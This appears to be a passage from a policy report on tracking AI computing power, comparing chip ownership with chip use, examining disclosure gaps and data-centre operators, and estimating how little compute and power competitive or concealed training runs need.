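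Epoch AI determines ownership by control rather than legal title, so it might count Anthropic as the owner of chips that Anthropic leases for five years and runs in dedicated buildings. A search for chip owners would then begin to find Anthropic.

### How the largest contracts disappear

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to find its contracts in other companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings with the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic wrote none of them, and most came from investment funds that held a stake in it.

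The most detailed filings about computing covered the smaller deals. SpaceX named Anthropic and gave the price. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, named Anthropic as the tenant of a 401 MW campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, on a 20-year lease, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. Anthropic's two largest deals known at the time were with Google, reportedly for up to a million TPUs, and with Amazon, reportedly worth nearly $100 billion. Google included its contract in a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars, without naming the customer. Amazon described its deal as an "amended commercial arrangement".

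Companies decide whether to disclose a contract based on whether it would matter to their own investors, which depends on its size relative to the rest of the business. Customer B's $5 billion was more than a third of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. The same payment would fall below the usual 10% disclosure threshold at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which each have quarterly revenue well above $50 billion. The companies that own the most chips therefore disclose the least in their accounts about who rents those chips. Even a customer above the threshold can appear as a percentage without a name.

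Companies sometimes name customers in press releases but not in their filings. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt owed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom called the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing but named Anthropic in its press release about the financing.

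The other way to learn about these contracts is from the tenant. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended prospectus commits Anthropic to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public only because Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. They showed that about half of OpenAI's $34 billion total costs went to Microsoft. A developer that stays private and has no leaks could keep such payments secret.

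### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) is a public attempt to estimate chip use directly. It covers five American developers and counts all the compute each has for research, training and inference, including rented compute. For a developer inside a larger company, it leaves out chips that the parent company rents to others or uses for unrelated work.

Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on power capacity, spending and known data centres. It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. It publishes the median result as its estimate, with an interval that contains 90% of the results.

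Anthropic is a good example, because its chips come from several designers. Epoch AI starts with about 1,380 MW of IT power, based on OpenAI's memo to its investors. It assumes that about 52% of this powers Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest powers Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, which average about 977:

H100e = 1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million

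The estimate depends much more on the power figure than on the guess about Trainium's share. Epoch AI found that raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Data centres offer a partial check on this estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about 470,000 and 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, though it is less sure that Anthropic is the only user of the Mississippi site. Together, the two sites could account for more than half of the 1.19 million. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so the total is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because they don't know how many of those chips Anthropic rented.

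The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column shows the top of each interval divided by the bottom, which indicates how uncertain each estimate is relative to its size.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
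| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was in two well-studied data centres that it owned and, at the time, used itself. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips, although those chips are not especially hard to count.

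Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. But that half includes some work that Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's, such as running Gemini models for business customers, and the other half includes work that Epoch AI doesn't count as DeepMind's, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* guesses that DeepMind has slightly under half of the total. The interval in the table runs from about a quarter to nearly two thirds of the 4 million.

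Meta has no cloud business, but its chip total is also hard to interpret because it uses many of its chips for advertising and recommendations. Outside analysts thought its chips were split about equally between recommendation systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta began renting computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the split could have changed a lot by December. The work is also hard to classify, because the systems that rank Instagram posts are now large transformers, the same general type of model as a chatbot.

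Outsiders can at least look for OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments to suppliers. Google doesn't have to publish a contract or an invoice when it moves chips from advertising to DeepMind. It may not even need to move them physically, since the same building can host both kinds of work. With Google, the chips' owner is therefore easy to identify, but the amount used for frontier AI is not. The reverse is true for OpenAI and Anthropic.

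Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to some developers' models, which they run on their own clouds. Whether this compute counts as the developer's is a question of definition, which better data wouldn't settle. Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use Claude this way, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Microsoft paid for the compute behind the OpenAI models it sold, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's published power figures probably exclude it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. An observer estimating how widely people use OpenAI's models would include it, but one estimating what OpenAI could train probably wouldn't, because OpenAI couldn't switch those chips to research.

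### Testing ownership against use

Suppose a regulator treated every company that owned at least 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025 as a likely frontier AI developer. The table compares the results of this ownership test with those of a test based on chip use.

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough calculations, because Epoch AI's published text doesn't give separate totals for them. Each is the company's estimated share of Nvidia's sales multiplied by the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold, and Amazon's also includes its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. The three figures add up to 5.8 million, about a million less than Epoch AI's totals for the hyperscalers imply, so they are probably too low. Even so, all three companies are well above the threshold.

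| Company | Owns (millions of H100e) | Uses for frontier AI (millions) | Flagged by ownership? | Flagged by use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | about 2.7 | No estimate | Yes | Unknown |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | about 2.1 | No estimate | Yes | Unknown |
| Oracle | about 1.0 | No estimate | Yes | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | No estimate | Yes | Unknown |
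| xAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 | No | Yes |

The ownership test flags seven companies, including three of the five frontier developers. It misses OpenAI and Anthropic, which were probably the largest and third-largest users of compute for frontier AI. The other four companies are flagged mainly because of their tenants' work. Oracle and CoreWeave are clear false alarms, since they mainly rent out their AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon are less clear, because both have divisions that train large models. Epoch AI thinks these divisions are much less advanced than the ones at Google and Meta and presumably use much less compute, but it doesn't know how much.

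Changing the threshold doesn't help. At one million H100e, the test excludes CoreWeave, but it also excludes xAI and so misses three of the five developers. Oracle is too close to the threshold to classify. At 100,000 H100e, the test would add Tesla and perhaps some smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms. It would still miss Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that matter most, even if the regulator lowered the threshold until it covered hundreds of companies.

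If chips are counted by who uses them rather than who owns them, all five developers are above a threshold of 500,000 H100e, even at the bottom of their intervals. At a threshold of one million, OpenAI and DeepMind are above it across their whole intervals and SpaceXAI is below it, but Anthropic and Meta could be on either side. Meta's median is only 4,000 H100e below the threshold, which is negligible given that its interval is a million wide.

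Epoch AI chose these five companies knowing they were frontier developers, so the perfect score at 500,000 is less impressive than it looks. A fair test would need estimates for every large user of AI chips, and some of those users would be false alarms too. For example, Meta's advertising and recommendation systems may have used around a million H100e, based on subtracting Superintelligence Labs' use from Meta's total. Epoch AI excludes these systems by deciding in advance which kinds of work count as frontier AI. The dataset also has no Chinese developers so far, which Epoch AI says is because it knows the American industry better, not because Chinese developers are less important.

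Measuring the chips a company uses avoids the worst errors of measuring the chips it owns, but only if someone has already worked out which companies to measure. Ownership is still useful for finding the cloud companies, which could tell a government who their customers are.

Estimates of use also take longer to produce. Epoch AI published its December 2025 figures in September 2026. By then Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, so the figures for Anthropic and SpaceXAI were out of date. Observers can update an estimate of ownership whenever a satellite image shows another building in operation, but they have to wait for a new contract, filing or leak to update an estimate of use.

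### Where a data centre is and who controls it

The country where a data centre stands is usually easy to establish, but it does not always show which government has power over the chips, because foreign companies run many of the world's data centres. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used an AI search tool to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They reviewed 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided the cloud service.

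Few projects had published chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues used the amount invested as a rough substitute for computing capacity. The American share of projects is very different from the American share of investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
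| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Measured by investment, American companies operated about half of these projects, and confirmed domestic operators ran only about a tenth. Richardson and colleagues combine the American share (48%) with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. They calculate that the US government might be able to claim legal authority over 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

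These estimates are very uncertain because some projects have no identified operator. If American companies ran all of these projects, their share of the investment would be 84% and the worldwide figure would rise to 93%. Including projects missing from the sample could lower the worldwide figure. Some governments deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, and Richardson and colleagues think Chinese data centres are especially likely to be missing. Also, the 54% figure is for large data centres in general, and AI chips may be distributed differently.

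The data are old for this industry, since collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. All 775 projects, including planned ones, came to $360 billion of investment, and Anthropic alone had signed leases worth nearly that much by June 2026. The percentages may have changed considerably since then, but the finding that foreign companies often operate data centres doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

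The host country can claim legal authority over a data centre because it stands there, the operator's home country because the operator is one of its companies, and a third country because the data belong to its citizens. Richardson and colleagues note that a government with a valid claim may still be unable to make anyone hand over data or switch off a customer's chips. To do so, the government needs the operator's cooperation or a way to compel it, and often an agreement with the host country as well.

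The operator's nationality doesn't reveal the developer's either. If a Norwegian company rented chips from Microsoft in Malaysia, the review would record an American operator in Malaysia. Even an observer who was certain of the operator and the location would have no reason to look in Norway.

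## Why computing power is a poor guide to who builds the strongest models

Even if an observer knew who was using every AI chip in the world, they wouldn't know what those users were doing with the chips or how good their models were. Leading developers use only a small part of their computing power to train the models they release, and several Chinese developers have built strong models with a few per cent of the leaders' computing power.

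### What the chips are doing

A developer can use the same chips to train a new model, test ideas for one, generate training data or answer customers' questions. The most detailed figures on how a developer divides its compute are for OpenAI in 2024 and come from documents that journalists saw. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) that year, and $1.8 billion on inference.

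Only a small part of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute went to final training runs for the models it released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour give a cost of roughly $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

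These numbers are uncertain, because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year. But two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their R&D spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

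The share of compute used for inference also changes from year to year and differs between companies. Inference was about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 still went to research and training, according to Epoch AI.

If final runs still took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 5% of its 1.74 million H100e for them, or 84,000 H100e on average. The number in any given month could be very different. Epoch AI points out that a developer with a million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. It could also put most of those chips into a single run, and outside observers would see the same total.

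The same uncertainty affects estimates for the whole world. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's running AI compute if new chips take three months to install, or 51% if they take six. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from May 2026, estimates their share at less than half, which holds unless installation is slow. The article suggests that much of the rest goes to developers of less advanced language models, companies running open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), and uses such as image generation, biology, robotics and ranking social-media posts.

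Large stocks of chips may become a better sign of frontier development, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long unless AI's effect on the economy becomes much larger.

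### Strong models from small fleets

DeepSeek is the best-known developer with strong models and relatively few chips. In July 2026, an apparent transcript of a four-hour meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated on the Chinese internet. The meeting concerned DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which took place in May according to Momentum Works (2026), a firm that translated parts of the document.

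Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed that the document is authentic. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Bloomberg hadn't verified it either. But the article's sources said that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The document therefore probably reflects a real meeting, though any number in it could still be wrong.

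Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to minutes seen by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If that means H100s, DeepSeek had about 1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2024. Most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months, so DeepSeek probably had considerably less when it trained V4, which it previewed on 24 April.

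The figure of 20,000 could be too high, because the H-series includes the H20, which Nvidia made slower so that it could sell it in China. It could also be too low. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and the figure may leave these out, along with restricted chips that Liang reportedly said the company could acquire. Liang is said to have compared the 16,000 Ascends to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, which would add roughly 10,000 H100e. Even a total of 30,000 would be a twentieth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers, was using at the end of 2025.

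The minutes also contain a claim that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about one twentieth of the computing power. Twenty times 20,000 is 400,000, which is close to OpenAI's total at the end of 2024 but less than a quarter of its total a year later. Liang may have been thinking of older figures, or of the compute used for individual models. Without knowing which, an observer can't use the ratio to estimate anything else.

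Published accounts provide firmer evidence about Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, those sums would rent about 12,000 and 8,000 H800s (a version of the H100 made for China) for a year. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owned, though Denain and Wu think it relied mainly on rented compute.

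Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, is a less obvious AI developer. It said it trained its model LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but did not name them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) infers the likely type from Meituan's statement that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. This rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, which have more, and points to the older 910B or something similar. A 910B is about 0.38 times as fast as an H100, so 50,000 of them are equivalent to about 19,000 H100e, close to DeepSeek's reported total. A regulator that examined only organisations with at least 100,000 H100e could easily miss both companies.

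### Working out the size of a training run

If a developer publishes enough about its model, outsiders can estimate the compute used to train it without knowing anything about the chips. The usual approximation is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces, often parts of words, into which developers split the training data. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a token, called active parameters, count in this calculation.

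LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Meituan's public description, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that about 48 billion are active for each token and that the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²), or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Cunningham found no published number of training tokens, so assumed 35 trillion, as for LongCat. With that assumption, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham's own figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵, which would correspond to about 38 trillion tokens.

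That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much data K3 was trained on. Moonshot trained its previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). With the same amount of data, K3 would have needed only about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 70 trillion tokens it would have needed 4.4 × 10²⁵. The actual totals are higher because the formula leaves out some pre-training calculations and all later training.

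Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 23 times the central estimate for K3. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on 70 trillion tokens, the ratio would be more than ten. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could pre-train a model like K3 in about three weeks, or six weeks with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's reported fleet would therefore be large enough for the pre-training run.

Denain and Wu's formula converts an estimate like this into money:

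Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Pre-training K3 would cost about $57 million, using values near the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges: an H800's 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculations) of 23%, and a price of $2.12 per chip-hour. OpenAI probably spent several times $57 million on the final run for GPT-4.5 alone.

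### How close these models are to the leaders

When Moonshot released K3, the model came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It scored 57, the highest of any open model. At most two companies had a stronger model on the index, so at least three of the five American developers in Epoch AI's dataset must have ranked below Moonshot at the time, although each had more than 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

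LongCat 2.0 is weaker overall than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In Meituan's comparison, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9%, against 93.6% for GPT-5.5 and 92.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that outside benchmarks put LongCat lower, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those benchmarks are probably a better guide to its overall ability, because Meituan chose the tests in its comparison.

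| Developer | Compute (H100e) | Pre-training of a recent model (FLOP) | Evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 at the end of 2025 | Not disclosed | GPT-5.5 ahead of LongCat 2.0 on most of Meituan's tests |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000, from leaked minutes | No estimate | 12–18 months behind American leaders, according to the same minutes |
| Meituan | About 19,000, if the chips were 910Bs | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in outside tests |
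| Moonshot | Unknown | 2.2 × 10²⁵, assuming 35 trillion tokens | Third on the Intelligence Index at release |

Estimates of the overall gap differ. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, researchers at Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. The two figures measure different things, since DeepSeek isn't always the leading open developer, and Liang may have been including American models that their developers hadn't released. Benchmarks may also favour developers who train with them in mind. Either gap is small for companies with such different amounts of compute.

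### Why a smaller amount of computing can be enough

Mixtures of experts are the easiest cause to quantify. LongCat leaves about 97% of its parameters inactive for each token. If all 1.6 trillion had been active, training on the same data would have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much. The equivalent calculation for K3 gives 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training took. A fully active model of the same size would probably be more capable, but the total number of parameters is still a very poor guide to the computing power a developer needed.

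Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pre-training. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models. According to DeepSeek, the new version performed substantially better than the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. Cunningham reports that V4-Flash's size and architecture hadn't changed since the April preview, and that the gains came from additional post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour.

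Much of this later work is a kind of inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a task, other programs score them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Cunningham explains that producing the attempts takes most of the time, and that separate copies of the model can do it independently. A developer can therefore use slower chips than it would want for pre-training. Even an observer who could see what the chips were doing might mistake this work for serving customers.

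A developer can improve its models without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation. Capability also depends on how much computing a model does when it answers. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that the model initially used its maximum "thinking effort" by default. More thinking effort raises the cost of each answer, but it isn't included in estimates of training compute.

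The cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling. Moonshot puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times that of K2, which came out a year earlier. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If both figures hold, the same result would cost a little under a third as much after one year. Falling costs make last year's level affordable to developers with far fewer chips, though they don't by themselves close the gap between companies, because the leaders benefit too.

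Finally, developers can learn from other companies' models. They can read published research, study how a competitor's model behaves, or train on its outputs (distillation). Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. An estimate of MiniMax's compute doesn't include the compute Anthropic used to develop Claude.

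It is harder to say how much followers gain from this. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that can learn from the leaders needs fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its R&D spending. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, which is a minimum because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the cost of the experiments behind them. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the comparison is inconclusive.

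### Why the largest developers still want more chips

There is still a serious case for using compute as an indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI regarded as the leaders in agentic coding in May 2026, were also among the largest users of AI chips. They would hardly commit hundreds of billions of dollars to more capacity if a few tens of thousands of chips were enough for their goals. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes growth in compute for training and research as crucial to progress. Epoch AI also thought GPT-5 was probably an exception, because OpenAI was gaining compute it could use for much larger runs.

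Followers are also using more computing power to train their models. By the same formula, pre-training K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens for K3, pre-training it took about seven times as much. Moonshot also made its training more efficient.

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, and that a programme on the scale of K3 could need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. At about five Ascends to one Nvidia Blackwell chip, this is 25,000 to 50,000 H100e. Building a model of this quality does seem to require a minimum fleet, but that fleet is less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the figure for B200s, it would fit in a data centre with about 40 MW of IT power.

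Liang reportedly regards compute as DeepSeek's main constraint. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors, according to the minutes, and he attributed differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. His view is relevant because he has built strong models with few chips, but he was speaking to people whose money would help buy more of them. In the translation by Momentum Works, he also put the gap in post-training down mainly to high-quality labelled data. He thought DeepSeek needed time to produce this data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast it could do so.

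Liang reportedly said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding on compute. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take roughly 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Denain and Wu's formula, that would cost around $440 million, or $4.4 billion with experiments if the final run is a tenth of the total. DeepSeek had raised about $7.4 billion, so the claim looks too pessimistic unless Liang had much more training data in mind or meant buying the chips instead of renting them. Export controls might also prevent DeepSeek from getting enough chips at any normal price.

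Blablová and Rahman (2025) argued in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that limited access to chips makes training frontier models much more expensive for Chinese developers but doesn't prevent it. Events since mostly support them, though Chinese hardware has advanced faster than some of their evidence suggested. They noted that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand of its chips, but a year later Meituan had used more than 50,000 Chinese chips in one run. Cunningham nevertheless thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

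Companies also need compute to serve customers, so a large fleet is partly a sign of commercial success. The number of chips needed depends on the company's models as well as its customers. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Its 16,000 Ascends could realistically handle 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran V4-Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. DeepSeek could therefore serve its paying customers with about 10,000 H100e, as long as most of them used the smaller model.

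### Which mistakes to expect

Nobody has published a good measurement of the correlation between a developer's total compute and the strength of its models. There are reasonable estimates of total compute for five American developers, a leaked figure for DeepSeek and almost nothing for Moonshot. Some definitions of a frontier model also make the link look stronger than it is. Cunningham notes that Epoch AI defines frontier models as the ten trained with the most compute at the time of their release. Under this definition, frontier developers will have a lot of compute whatever their models can do.

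Computing power and model strength are probably strongly correlated across the industry, since most companies have neither many AI chips nor a competitive model. The correlation is much weaker among companies that do have competitive models. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI judged it behind in agentic coding the following May. Meta Superintelligence Labs had computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips and was still trying to catch up. A large fleet of chips shows that a company can afford to compete, but its research may be less effective or its chips may be used for other work.

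The more serious errors for a regulator are at the low end of computing power. A.X K2 is a 688-billion-parameter model built for a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to pre-train it on 512 B200 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Those chips would need about 1.1 MW of IT power, far too little to notice in satellite images. A.X K2 is little evidence of what it takes to match the leading models, but Moonshot's K3 came close to them with a training run that was probably less than a tenth the size of Grok 4's.

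Compute is therefore a better guide to who can reach a new level of capability first than to who will reach it soon afterwards. This matters less to a government following commercial competition than to one worried about a particular dangerous ability. That government has to expect developers with a few tens of thousands of H100e to reach the ability months after the leaders, and a list of the world's largest chip fleets won't include them.

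## Computing power that public signals miss

A 20 MW data centre on an industrial estate can go unnoticed for years even if nobody is trying to hide it. Its owner may have had no reason to announce it, and the local authority may not publish permits. Other sites may be missing from public lists because someone is concealing them. An observer with more time and better images will gradually find the unnoticed sites, but concealed sites are harder to find because their owners can respond to what the observer does.

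Most of the computing power missing from Epoch AI's database has probably just gone unnoticed, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is deliberately hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest a rough upper limit on concealment. Epoch AI's ownership estimates attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to named companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge, without calculating it, that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Even if they are right, the limit rules out very little, because a million H100e is about as much as Stargate Abilene holds.

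### How small a site can be

Whether a missing site matters depends on what a developer could train there. The number of chips needed for a training run is:

H100e = training FLOP ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation × seconds)

Cunningham estimated Kimi K3's training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would need about 5,200 H100e if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. B200s provide 1,200 H100e per megawatt, so the run would use between 4 and 5 MW.

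The table repeats the calculation for larger runs and less efficient chips. The last column uses the ratio that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Huawei's Horinger site.

| Training run over 90 days | H100e | MW with B200s | MW with H100s | MW with Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for Kimi K3) | 5,200 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 21,700 | 18 | 32 | 45 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 108,000 | 90 | 160 | 230 |

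Even a training run the size of Grok 4's would fit in a 90 MW data centre full of B200s, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW. Developers with a choice use much larger sites, partly because they want to finish sooner, and halving the training time requires twice as many chips.

These figures are minimums. They assume training with 8-bit numbers, and 16-bit numbers would require about twice as many chips. Experiments add much more. Cunningham estimates that a whole development programme on the scale of K3 would take 21 to 42 MW of B200s for much of a year. But a developer can run its experiments in a different building from the final training run, so an observer could find one site and miss the other.

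The final training run doesn't have to take place in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres. They expect it to become practical to divide a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would use about 6 MW, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site.

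The minimum is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, and that chips' computing per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. If both trends continue, the power needed falls almost fivefold a year, and a year from now a site could match K3 with less than 1 MW. The chip estimate fits Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which gives the site about 840 H100e per megawatt now and projects 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028, an increase of about 1.65 times a year. The threefold figure is less certain because it comes from older models, and Moonshot put its own gain over the year before K3 at about 2.5 times.

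### Thousands of candidates

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, Pilz and Heim thought the range for sites above 10 MW was probably too low, because it left out many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown a lot since then.

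A 4.5 MW site falls between the two thresholds. If the number of data centres changes smoothly between them, somewhere between 600 and 2,300 were at least that large. Most of them presumably hold ordinary servers. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that over 80% of data-centre power was used for work other than AI. That share must be lower now, but the growth in AI has been concentrated in much bigger buildings.

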